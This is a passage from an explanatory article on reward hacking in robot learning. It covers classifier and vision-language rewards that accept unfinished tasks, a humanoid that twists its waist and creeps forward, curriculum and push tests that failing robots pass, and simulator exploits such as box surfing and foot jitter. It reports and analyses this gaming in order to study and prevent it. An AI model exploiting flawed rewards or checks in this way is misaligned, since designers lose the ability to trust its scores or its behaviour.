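These are averages over five runs, and lower is better. With the ordinary classifier, the ant ended barely closer to its goal than it started. In a variant of the experiment that required success at least once instead of at every step, it ended 3.93 away, farther than it started.

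Removing reward hacking may not explain the whole improvement, because VICE also beat the true reward on two tasks, and a policy can't hack the true reward. The true reward was zero outside the goal region, so it gave the policy little guidance until the robot got there. VICE's scores seem to have risen more gradually as the robot approached the goal, which may also explain some of its advantage over the ordinary classifier.

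### The same idea on a real arm

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, applied the method to a physical Sawyer arm with seven joints. The policy received only an 84-by-84-pixel colour image. The tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user supplied 80 images of success for each task.

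The researchers also had a person label some images during training. At regular intervals, the software showed the person the highest-scoring image since the last query, and the person said whether it showed a success. Many systems request labels for the images they are least certain about, but Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work well. Because the policy is trained to reach images with high scores, a harmful mistake is most likely to involve an image the classifier is confident about. The person labelled 25 images for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, out of thousands of steps. Training took between an hour and a half and four hours.

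The table gives success rates over ten trials for each method.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Only the combined method worked on all three tasks. When the person answers "yes", it gains a new example of success, but a "no" adds nothing because the image is already among the failures. A shortage of success examples may explain why VICE alone failed with the mug, since it had 80 success images, while Fu and colleagues used 10,000 for their simulated pusher.

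Ten trials leave much uncertainty. An arm with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about once in every 20 such tests. The success rates also don't show why the ordinary classifier failed. The arm may have found images that fooled it, or the scores may have given too little guidance to learn from. Telling these apart would require comparing the classifier's scores with what the arm did.

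One comparison in the cloth task is easier to interpret. Singh and colleagues trained another policy with a simple formula that rewarded the gripper for getting close to a chosen end position. The gripper moved straight there and failed to drape the cloth over the box, because no straight path can do that. This policy received the gripper's position but no image, so it couldn't have responded to the cloth. Still, a real robot satisfied its reward formula while failing the task.

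Later projects kept using VICE, although it needs care. *REBOOT* (2023), which trains a robot hand to manipulate objects, found that strong smoothing was essential to keep the classifier stable. One smoothing technique, which Singh and colleagues also used, blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. The classifier's score then tends to rise gradually as the robot approaches success instead of jumping from near 0 to near 1.

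None of this would have detected the 2017 gripper's fake grasp if it had produced the same image as a real one. That image would appear among both the successes and the failures, so the classifier would have to give both grasps the same score. VICE corrects a classifier that misclassifies images, but it can't supply information the camera never recorded. The robot needs a second camera or a sensor in its fingers to get that information.

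### Vision-language models as judges

Engineers have to train a new classifier of this kind for each task. Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures, could save that work. An engineer can describe the task in words, show the model a video of the attempt and ask whether the robot succeeded.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task, using only a vision-language model's judgement as the reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The model often predicted success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut. The arm that held on to its brick had a similar problem, but its designers had chosen to reward holding, whereas here the instruction specified the finished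 assembly and the model misjudged when it was complete.

The evidence is stronger than for the gripper because a simulator has the exact position of every object. The researchers could therefore record true success alongside the model's assessments and see the two diverge.

The remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts. In simulation, it uses three demonstrations of the task. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successively later moments, and labels each clip as finished or unfinished. The judge then classifies every clip. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. If the new instruction scores better, it replaces the old one. This process repeats for 100 steps.

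The score is

share of unfinished clips the judge rejects + 0.01 × share of finished clips it accepts

Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. A judge that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00, while one that accepts every finished clip and only 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. Once a search reaches an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, it rarely moves on, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times from different starting points and keep the best result.

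On a task of picking up a can and putting it in its place, the judge accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all the finished ones when given the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, and the score rose from about 0.75 to 1.007. The judge now misses almost a third of the true successes. If those misses are spread evenly, a policy that always succeeds still receives an average reward of 0.688 per run and one that always fails receives nothing, so a policy can learn from this reward, though more slowly.

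The zero warrants some caution because it comes from the same demonstrations that the search used to choose the instruction. Every unfinished clip is also part of a competent attempt, and a policy optimizing for reward may find poses that no competent demonstrator would produce.

Training a policy is a better test, and Demo2Reward performed fairly well. On four simulated tasks, even policies trained with the true reward peaked at success rates of around 60–80%. The rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% and nearly matched the true reward's results on one task. The researchers also trained a physical Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. With the original instruction, the judge produced frequent false positives and the arm learned a much weaker policy. After about 100 attempts, the rewritten instruction gave a success rate 20% higher, similar to that of a hand-written success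 test. This result comes from one task with three training runs, but it shows that false positives from a vision-language judge can impair learning on a real arm too.

Some of the new instructions are odd. One calls a blue stick red because that matches how the judge misperceives the scene. This wording improves the verdicts but makes the instruction harder for a person to check. A change in lighting or camera position might undo the benefit, and Gumbsch and colleagues name changed visual conditions as a limitation.

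*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how vision-language models can give the same robot run different rewards when someone rephrases the instruction. An engineer who finds a good instruction therefore has little reason to assume that a close paraphrase will work as well.

More specialised models make simple mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots, on recordings of real robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the robot still held a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. It gave 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot had opened a drawer as instructed. Scoring a success too low slows learning, but scoring an unfinished task as complete can teach the robot to stop early.

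The RoboReward researchers also fine-tuned a vision-language model on a large set of robot data to give scores from 1 to 5. When Gumbsch and colleagues used that model as the reward on their four simulated tasks, the policies had no meaningful success. Gumbsch and colleagues developed a competing method, and their comparison is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other robots and tasks.

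An obscured view can mislead machine judges, much as it misled people. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* that generated robot videos could score well when blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical defects. Their judge gives no reward if the video doesn't show something essential to the task. The same rule could help with a real gripper, as long as the judge can detect that its view is blocked.

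### When the robot pushes instead of grasping

Vision-language-action models control the robot directly, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers have mostly trained them to imitate demonstrations, so their performance depends on the quality and number of those demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can help overcome this limit because it lets the robot try actions nobody has shown it.

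SimpleVLA-RL, which trains such models with reinforcement learning, reports a behaviour called "pushcut". The reward depended only on the outcome, and the robot learned to push an object into place instead of grasping it. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was to get the object to a certain spot, the robot satisfied both the proxy reward and the true objective, though in a way its designers hadn't expected. Singh and colleagues, for example, wanted their arm to push the mug onto the coaster.

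Suppose instead that the object is a full cup of coffee, or that the designer wanted the robot to practise grasping for later tasks. A push may then spill the coffee or teach the wrong skill while still earning the full reward. The same movement is now a hack because the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. The hovering gripper differs from both cases because it never moved the object, and so failed the task on any reasonable reading.

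A designer who wants the robot to grasp the object could add a reward for grasping, but the robot might hold on to the object indefinitely, as the brick-stacking arm did. The designer could also make pushing fail, for example by putting a raised edge around the target during training. The reward can then stay as simple as before, and the robot has to lift the object to earn it.

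## The humanoid whose reward ignored its waist

A robot rewarded only for where an object ends up is free to push it there. Walking gives a robot far more freedom, because it can cover the same ground at the same speed in many different postures. Bora, an independent researcher in London, described this problem in a single-author preprint from October 2026. The humanoid existed only in simulation, and its reward did not cover its waist. All the results come from one line of training with a single random seed, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

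The humanoid is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69.35 kilograms. The policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg and one that turns the waist left or right, while separate controllers position the ten arm and neck joints. Bora trained the policy on a laptop, using 2,048 simulated copies of the robot in parallel. Over four stages, the same policy learned to stand and walk, to walk faster, to keep its balance during quick arm movements, and to follow target movements with its legs. This took about 13,500 updates and 14 hours. The simulated masses are those of solid parts, and the motor limits are the simulator's own, not those of the motors Bora intends to use.

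### A twisted waist and better scores

Bora had copied a waist-twisting penalty from the settings of another robot, which turns by rotating its legs at the hips. The new humanoid's hips cannot rotate that way, so the penalty seemed out of place, and Bora removed it for training on rough terrain. The waist then turned to 45°, the end of its range, and stayed there on every step.

In the training logs, the twisted waist looked like an improvement. The policy with the twist had a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of runs, while the corrected policy had a reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The rewards are not strictly comparable if the corrected formula includes a term for the waist, but the fall rates are, and the twist may really have helped the robot balance. For most purposes other than staying upright, it is a poor solution, because the chest and arms point well away from the direction of travel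 and the waist cannot turn any further that way. On a physical robot, the motor might also press constantly against the end stop.

A small incentive is enough to produce this extreme result. Suppose that twisting the waist raises the return by 0.1 per radian through its effect on balance. The best angle is then the largest one available, 45° or 0.785 radians. The best angle would be the same if the incentive were only 0.001 per radian. Training might take longer to reach it, but nothing in the reward would favour a smaller angle.

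With a penalty of μq², the total effect of the angle is 0.1q − μq². Its slope, 0.1 − 2μq, is zero at q = 0.05/μ. If μ is 0.5, the best angle is 0.1 radians, or about 6°. If μ is 0.05, the formula gives 1 radian, which is beyond the joint's range, so the waist still ends up at 45°. The penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the incentive before the joint reaches its limit.

The argument holds only if twisting the waist further keeps increasing the reward over the joint's whole range. If balance were best with the waist at 10°, the waist would settle near 10° even without a penalty. Many joints that a reward omits probably settle somewhere harmless. Bora's evidence for such an incentive is the result itself, and the preprint does not identify what the robot gained from the twist.

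Bora's eventual remedy was to give the waist a job. The software sends the policy a target angle of up to 0.7 radians (40°) to either side, which is zero half the time, and the robot earns

exp(−(q − target)²/0.2²)

This reward is 1 when the waist is at its target. An error of 0.1 radians reduces it to 0.78, and if the target is zero, a waist angle of 45° reduces it to almost nothing. Across the four stages, the average waist error was between 0.057 and 0.067 radians, or under 4°.

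Other humanoid projects already had terms like this. *ULC* (2025), a controller for walking and handling objects, uses the same formula and width of 0.2 for torso rotation. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) also rewards the robot for following a commanded torso angle, and adds a penalty when the waist motor nears its torque limit. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) does not penalise the waist angle up to 1.4 radians, about 80°, but penalises it heavily beyond that. An engineer who uses one of these formulas starts with this protection, but can lose it by deleting a term that seems unnecessary, as Bora did.

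### Creeping forward on the command to stand still

The humanoid also crept forward whenever its commanded speed was zero. The reward did include speed, in a term with the same form as ANYmal's, exp(−v²/0.25), where v is here the drift in metres per second.

The flat top of this curve is the problem. For small v, the curve is close to 1 − 4v², so a drift of 0.01 metres a second costs only 0.0004. Suppose that drifting makes balance slightly easier, since Bora suggests that stepping forward is easier than standing still, and that this is worth a·v. The total is then roughly

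1 − 4v² + av

The slope at v = 0 is a, so any positive a makes some drift better than none. The best speed is about a/8. With a = 0.8, the robot drifts at 0.1 metres a second, or six metres a minute.

Increasing the weight of the speed term doesn't solve this. Doubling it halves the drift by lowering the best speed to a/16, but no weight brings the drift to zero. The speed term is a curve that is flat at its top, so close enough to zero speed it changes less than the linear term does.

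Bora therefore added a linear penalty, −λ|v|, applied only when the command is zero. Near v = 0, the robot now gains av and loses λv, so standing still scores higher than drifting slightly whenever λ is larger than a. This guarantees only that zero scores higher than nearby speeds, and an engineer does not know a in advance. With λ = 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres a second. Even the lower figure is 60 centimetres a minute, which could matter for a robot standing next to a table.

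Other recent humanoid rewards include similar terms, but for posture instead of speed. *STEP* (2026) uses a speed curve of the same width and adds a penalty for bent joints when the command is close to zero. *SSR* (2026) penalises the robot in proportion to how far its joints are from their default angles, again only when it should be standing still.

### Tests that a failing robot could pass

A twisted waist or a steady drift is easy to see on video, but engineers who run thousands of simulated robots rely mostly on summary numbers, and some of Bora's were misleading.

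Robots often learn from a *curriculum*, in which the software makes the task harder as the policy improves. Bora used one to teach the humanoid to lift one leg while standing on the other. The robot had to follow a hand-written sequence of joint angles, and the software enlarged the movement whenever the average error was below 0.25 radians, about 14°.

The average covered ten joints and the whole movement. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians. If a miss of that size lasts for 30% of the movement, it adds only

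1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, far below the threshold. Even with every other joint off by 0.05 radians, the hip could have missed by more than a full turn and still passed. The robot had simply kept both feet on the ground. A rule against falling did not catch this, since a robot on two feet rarely falls. The software raised the difficulty seven times, about as often as its settings allowed, and never held the robot back.

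Bora argues that training puts pressure on such tests as well as on rewards, because a test selects the policies that pass it. The leg lift is weak support for that claim, since every version passed the test and so it ruled none out. The robot kept its feet down because copying the target pose would have tipped it over, as the centre of mass in that pose was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Falling carried a large penalty, and the robot could avoid it by keeping both feet down while still matching most of the other joint angles.

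Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting positions and exploration, but none produced a real leg lift. Correcting the target helped: leaning the supporting leg by 20° moved the centre of mass to within two centimetres of where it had to be. When the simulator played back the corrected joint angles without a learned policy, the foot stayed off the ground for the whole movement.

A separate measure of foot height was wrong for another reason. During training it showed 61–69% of the target height, but the policy didn't lift the foot at all once Bora turned off the random noise that training adds to the policy's commands. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight.

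Bora now recommends checking the largest error among the joints that should move, and counting a foot as lifted only when it carries less than one newton. Engineers should also log how often a test holds the robot back. If it never does, they have no evidence that it can detect a failure.

The most misleading number came from a safety test. The software started a group of simulated robots together, let them walk for a fixed time, pushed them all at once and counted the falls. A sideways push of 0.5 metres a second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres a second from the same side knocked over 50%. Because the robots had started together, they were all at the same point in their stride when the push came. At some points, a strong push may send a robot onto the foot it is about to put down, while a weak one leaves it without support. Testing more robots would not have fixed the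 problem, because they would have been at the same point in their stride too.

Bora then pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, longer than a full step cycle. The table gives the share of robots that fell, combining the results for pushes from four directions.

| Robot | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
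| Standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now cause more falls, as expected, and the apparent difference between left and right has disappeared. This was a measurement error rather than reward hacking, because no policy was exploiting the original test. Still, an engineer who believed the first numbers might have spent weeks training the robot against the wrong pushes.

### The humanoid that slid on its hips

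Designers put some of their requirements in the rules for ending a run, rather than in the reward or a test. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that looks for many different gaits instead of one best gait. It describes each gait by the share of time that each foot touches the ground. A jumping gait, for instance, had the left foot down 30% of the time and the right foot 22%. For each combination of these shares, the algorithm keeps the policy that scores best at moving forward stably with little energy.

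In the usual simulated humanoid task, the run ends if the torso drops below a set height. This rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would collect penalties that count against the good steps.

The researchers removed the rule out of curiosity. They had assumed that some combinations were impossible, especially one in which neither foot ever touches the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet were off the ground almost all the time. Dharna and colleagues compare the humanoid to an earlier six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

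The height rule had acted as a large penalty for falling. If a humanoid earns one point per step in a run of 1,000 steps, a fall at step 100 that ends the run makes it lose 900 points. Without the rule, a fall reduces the robot's reward only if it moves more slowly on the floor, and nothing else in the task required it to walk upright.

This is a milder case than the twisted waist. The algorithm searched for unusual gaits, and sliding is unusual, so the researchers got more or less what they had asked for. The account also gives no speeds, so it is unclear whether a robot trained only to move fast would have learned to slide.

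### When an omitted quantity gets worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about rewards that leave something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's reward covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers.

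Under these assumptions, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without losing reward and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does earn reward. That would increase its total reward, so the optimisation would not have settled on that state.

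For example, suppose a robot divides its effort between speed x and care y, with x² + y² at most 100, and its owner values x + y. It starts at x = 6 and y = 8, which is worth 14 to the owner. If the reward covers only speed, the robot ends at x = 10 and y = 0, which is worth 10. On the way it passes through x = y ≈ 7.07, worth about 14.1, so the owner sees a slight improvement before the value falls.

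The loss in this example is modest because care cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit, which roughly requires two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as is usual when people benefit less and less from more of the same thing. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. Optimising the incomplete reward then eventually leaves the person worse off than any given level, whichever attributes the reward covers.

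The waist's behaviour fits the first result fairly well if the attribute is how close the waist is to facing forward. The reward omitted this attribute, and it fell to its minimum when the waist turned to the joint's 45° limit. That limit kept the harm small, but damage to a gearbox or a person has no similar limit.

But real robots do not always satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes that the robot gains something whenever it sacrifices an attribute omitted from its reward. A walking robot gains nothing by scratching the paint on a distant wall, so leaving the wall out of its reward is harmless. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises fully, but real training often stops early, perhaps while the owner is still benefiting.

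A reward that covers everything can still be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example in which an otherwise correct reward also gives the agent a little for reaching a useful intermediate state. If this extra reward is a twentieth of the reward for the real goal, the best policy can be to stay in the intermediate state forever, because reaching the goal sends the agent on a long detour before it can earn anything again.

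Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot can keep every attribute omitted from the reward unchanged, a suitable reward for the remaining attributes improves the person's situation, but this requires the robot to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. They prove that this works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Bora did something similar informally by looking at the robot, noticing the waist and putting it back into the reward.

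### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proposed that the robot itself should allow for omissions in the reward function. Designers usually check that a reward works in the training situations they have in mind. The robot can therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and give that evidence less weight the more a new situation differs from those in training.

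Their example is a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass, preferring dirt. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward does not penalise it. The robot considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write the actual formula if each of them were correct:

P(written reward, given a true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true-reward score, in the training situations, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β represents the designer's competence. If β is large, the robot's calculations assume that the designer chose a written reward that works very well in training.

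Suppose a dirt path to the target takes ten steps and a shortcut takes six, one of them across lava. The robot loses a point for each step. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, so the shortcut scores −6 and the dirt path −10. The robot also considers that lava's true value could be −50 or +50. The training map had no lava, so all three values lead to the same behaviour there, and the robot has no reason to prefer one of them. If it averages them, lava is still worth 0 and it takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst of the plausible values. The shortcut then scores −56, and the robot stays on the dirt.

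Tests of the method used simulated grid maps and measured how often the robot entered a lava square. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. A robot using the method reliably avoided lava, while one that took the written reward literally often entered it.

Another version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot could not determine which sensor the designer meant it to use, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

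In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and no signal for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used the raw measurements directly. Both robots did worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because some lava squares were likely to be classified as targets. The cautious robot reasoned from behaviour that now depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. This made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

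These are small grid worlds, and the mistakes came from the experimenters' model of a designer, not from real engineers. The method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is much harder for a humanoid with 11 joints than for a robot on a grid. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer in such cases.

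Inverse reward design would probably not have fixed Bora's waist. The method assumes that the written reward produced good behaviour in training, but the waist was already twisted to 45° then. A robot using the method would take that posture as evidence that its designer approved of it. The method is better suited to things that were missing from training, such as people near a walking robot that has trained only on empty simulated terrain.

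## What happens when policies trained in simulation run on real robots

The humanoid's twisted waist would probably have looked much the same on a physical robot, since the fault was in the reward. Other behaviours depend on errors in the simulator and stop working on a real machine. These errors often go unnoticed until *sim-to-real transfer*, when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

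Teams still train in simulation because it is much faster. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) used 912 days of simulated experience to train a miniature humanoid to play one-against-one soccer. The physical robot runs for at most ten minutes on a battery charge, so the same practice would take more than 130,000 charges.

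### What a simulator gets wrong

At each short time step, a simulator adds up the forces on every part of the robot and works out how the parts will move. The swing of a rigid leg is easy to calculate accurately, but a foot hitting the floor is much harder because the sole and the floor both deform slightly and large forces come and go within milliseconds. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, replaces these details with a soft contact, and the engineer chooses its softness and damping.

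Simulations often represent friction as a single number. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) present a four-legged research robot that costs about $2,200 in parts and comes with a MuJoCo simulation. They measured friction by standing the robot on a tilted plate of the floor material and got a coefficient of 0.6, which corresponds to slipping at about 31°. But the real friction changed as the robot walked, because fine dust came off the fibreboard floor and affected the grip of its feet.

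The simulated motors of the soccer robot deliver whatever torque the controller requests, up to a limit, but the real robot's behaviour was very sensitive to how full the battery was. Real motors also heat up, which Lupu and colleagues describe as difficult to model. By their estimate, the knees of a cheaper version of the Ant need 0.54 newton-metres of torque when two legs carry the robot, but the motors are rated for only 0.28. In a stress test with a heavy load on the robot, one of these motors reached 72°C and shut down after about half an hour, which would not happen in a simulation that leaves out temperature.

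Most simulators also leave out wear. The real soccer robots' hip joints worked loose and their joint sensors drifted out of calibration, so the robots needed regular maintenance.

### Wrong physics or wrong reward

A *simulator exploit* is behaviour that earns reward only because the simulated physics is wrong. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Two teams played in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps, and the hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, where they could see over the wall.

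This "box surfing" worked because the software let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and take it along. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because as they pull the crate forward, their feet push it backward with equal force. The reward itself was sound, since the seekers received it for seeing hiders, which they did.

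An engineer can often tell the two faults apart by computing the same reward on the real robot. If the reward stays high and the behaviour is still wrong, the reward function is at fault. The arm that turned its brick over would still earn a high reward, since a real brick can also be turned over. If the reward drops sharply, the simulator's physics is the more likely cause. A drop alone does not prove that the policy exploited the simulator, because the policy may have met conditions unlike those it trained on.

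Simulator errors and reward flaws overlap when a simulator leaves out damage. A kick that would break a real gear carries no penalty in simulation, partly because the simulated gear can't break and partly because the reward function has no term for gears. Adding breakable gears to the simulator might not be enough, because discounting gives delayed damage so little weight. The engineer has to penalize each impact when it happens.

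### Training on many versions of the physics

Engineers can rarely correct every error in a simulator, so they often train the policy on many slightly different simulators. This is *domain randomisation*. Before each run, the software draws values for quantities such as friction and mass at random from ranges that the engineer has set. Training then maximises the average return over the N versions drawn:

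(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R₁ is the policy's return in the first version, R₂ in the second, and so on.

Suppose a robot can slide forward by shaking its feet, but only when the simulated floor has a certain softness. If one of five versions of the simulation has that floor, shaking earns 30 points there and nothing in the others, an average of 6. Ordinary walking earns 20 points in every version, so training on all five favours walking, whereas training only on the version with that floor would favour shaking.

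The method fails if the trick works in all five versions, for instance because they share the same faulty contact model. It also can't prepare a policy for physics that every version leaves out, such as gear wear, no matter how widely friction is varied. Very wide ranges may also make a policy slow and cautious everywhere, because it has to cope with both ice and rubber.

### The soccer robot's knees

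The soccer robot is a Robotis OP3, a commercial model that is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorised joints. Haarnoja and colleagues randomised only a few quantities in simulation so that the policies would not become too cautious. Floor friction varied between 0.5 and 1.0, joint angles could be off by up to 2.9°, and sensor readings arrived 10 to 50 milliseconds late. The software also added up to half a kilogram to the torso, a seventh of the robot's weight, and pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Policies trained without these variations and pushes fell over every step or two on the real robot and could not score.

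Even with randomisation, the robot's knee gears broke, because fast gaits and hard kicks put heavy loads on the knees when the feet struck the floor or the ball. The researchers therefore added a penalty on knee torque. In the paper's main text, the penalty applies to peaks above 5 newton-metres, added up over time. The simulated motors can produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so larger peaks must come from something else, such as an impact. The paper's list of reward terms gives a simpler description, in which the penalty is based on the size of the knee torque and has a weight of 0.01.

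On the simpler description, an impact of 10 newton-metres lasting one time step subtracts 0.1 points. Walking at half a metre a second adds 0.05 points per time step, so the impact cancels two time steps of that reward. A gait that jars the knee with every stride therefore loses many points. But a goal is worth 1,000 points, so the penalty could hardly deter a damaging kick if that kick were the only way to score. It can still favour a gentler kick that scores just as often.

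A second term dealt with posture. In simulation, the robot often leaned forward to walk faster, but the real robot tended to fall on its face when it did this. Haarnoja and colleagues added a reward of up to 0.02 points per step for staying upright. The robot receives all of it when its tilt is below 11.5° and none above about 23°. Ignoring the reward for goals, a steep lean now increases the total reward only if it makes the robot more than 0.2 metres a second faster. The researchers discouraged leaning, which is not wrong in itself, to compensate for a gap between the simulator and the real robot.

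With both terms, the policies "rarely broke knee gears". The paper gives no count of breakages before or after, and the researchers did not train a policy without the knee penalty, because they considered the penalty necessary for transfer. They had also softened the robot's falls with bumpers and rubber floor tiles, and modified its hips to spread the load. The explanation for the knee damage is plausible, but the size of the penalty's effect is unknown.

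The performance figures are firmer. The table compares the learned policy with the scripted movements available for the robot.

| Measure | Scripted, real robot | Learned, simulation | Learned, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Turning speed (radians/s) | 0.71 | 3.19 | 2.85 |
| Time to get up (s) | 2.52 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Ball speed, kick from standing (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.02 |

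The learned policy kept most of its speed on the real robot and walked slightly faster than in simulation. It turned quickly by spinning on the corner of one foot, but the robot fell in 3 of 13 turning trials. The researchers repeated those trials, so the average covers only successful turns and doesn't reflect the risk of falling. The scripted controller stayed upright in all ten of its trials.

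In a longer test, the robot had ten seconds to get up from the floor and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on hardware, a difference that could be due to chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball in every attempt.

More accurate simulated physics would not have prevented some of the policy's earlier failures, because a real robot could have behaved the same way. The researchers normally trained separate policies for getting up and for scoring, then combined them. Without this separate training, a simulated robot rewarded only for goals rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. With the full reward, which penalised being on the ground, the robot got up and stood still.

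### The Ant that jittered and the Ant that wore out its feet

The Open Ant provides a cleaner example of a simulator exploit, because its reward is so simple. The robot earns the distance it has moved in a target direction since the last time step:

r = (p_now − p_before) · u

In this formula, p is the robot's position on the floor and u is an arrow of length 1 in the target direction. The dot means that the reward counts movement along the arrow and ignores sideways movement, so a robot that moves 3 centimetres along the arrow earns 3 centimetres' worth of reward. An overhead camera measures the physical robot's position, so the same formula works in simulation and on the real robot.

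In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet. The commands flipped between extremes, a pattern known as bang-bang control, and the simulated robot slid forward. The physical robot could not reproduce this movement. The reward measured forward progress correctly, but the simulated physics was flawed, which Lupu and colleagues attribute to imperfect dynamics or contact. They describe the behaviour and show it on video but report no speeds or counts from these early runs.

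To fix it, they sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until these commands no longer moved the robot across the floor. They also slowed the response of the simulated motors with a time constant of 0.12 seconds, because the simulated controller was reacting too aggressively to small errors. The high-frequency test needs no trained policy, so an engineer can run it before training starts, but it only detects the kind of trick that the engineer has thought of.

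Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in the simulator without domain randomisation and picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres a second. All ten walked in the right direction when run for ten minutes each on the physical Ant, but their ranking changed. The fastest policy in simulation came sixth on the real robot, so an engineer who deployed only that one would have missed five better policies. The robot's power and data cables hindered some policies more than others, which makes these runs an imperfect measure.

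The researchers also trained policies directly on the robot, using two learning algorithms. One was Sarsa(λ), which the 1998 bicycle experiment had also used. In five trials with Sarsa(λ), the robot learned to walk slowly, at 2 to 4 centimetres a second, within about an hour. Learning on hardware rules out simulator exploits because the robot has to move across a real floor.

Training on a real robot also wears it out. The Ant gradually made holes in its feet as it learned, which would not have happened in simulation, and the researchers protected the feet with rubbery 3D-printed socks. A leg broke during one run and took ten minutes to repair. The reward counts only distance, so damage lowered it only if it slowed the robot down. There is no sign that the holes increased the reward, which makes them a side effect of walking rather than reward hacking.

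Lupu and colleagues designed the Ant to withstand random exploration, with oversized motors and legs that can't hit each other. They warn that making more complex robots this robust could take much more effort.

### A language model that writes the reward

The soccer researchers added their two protective terms after seeing robots break and fall. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*DrEureka*, 2024) asked whether a language model could write such terms in advance and also choose how to randomise the simulated physics. They used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and tested the results on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 metres a second.

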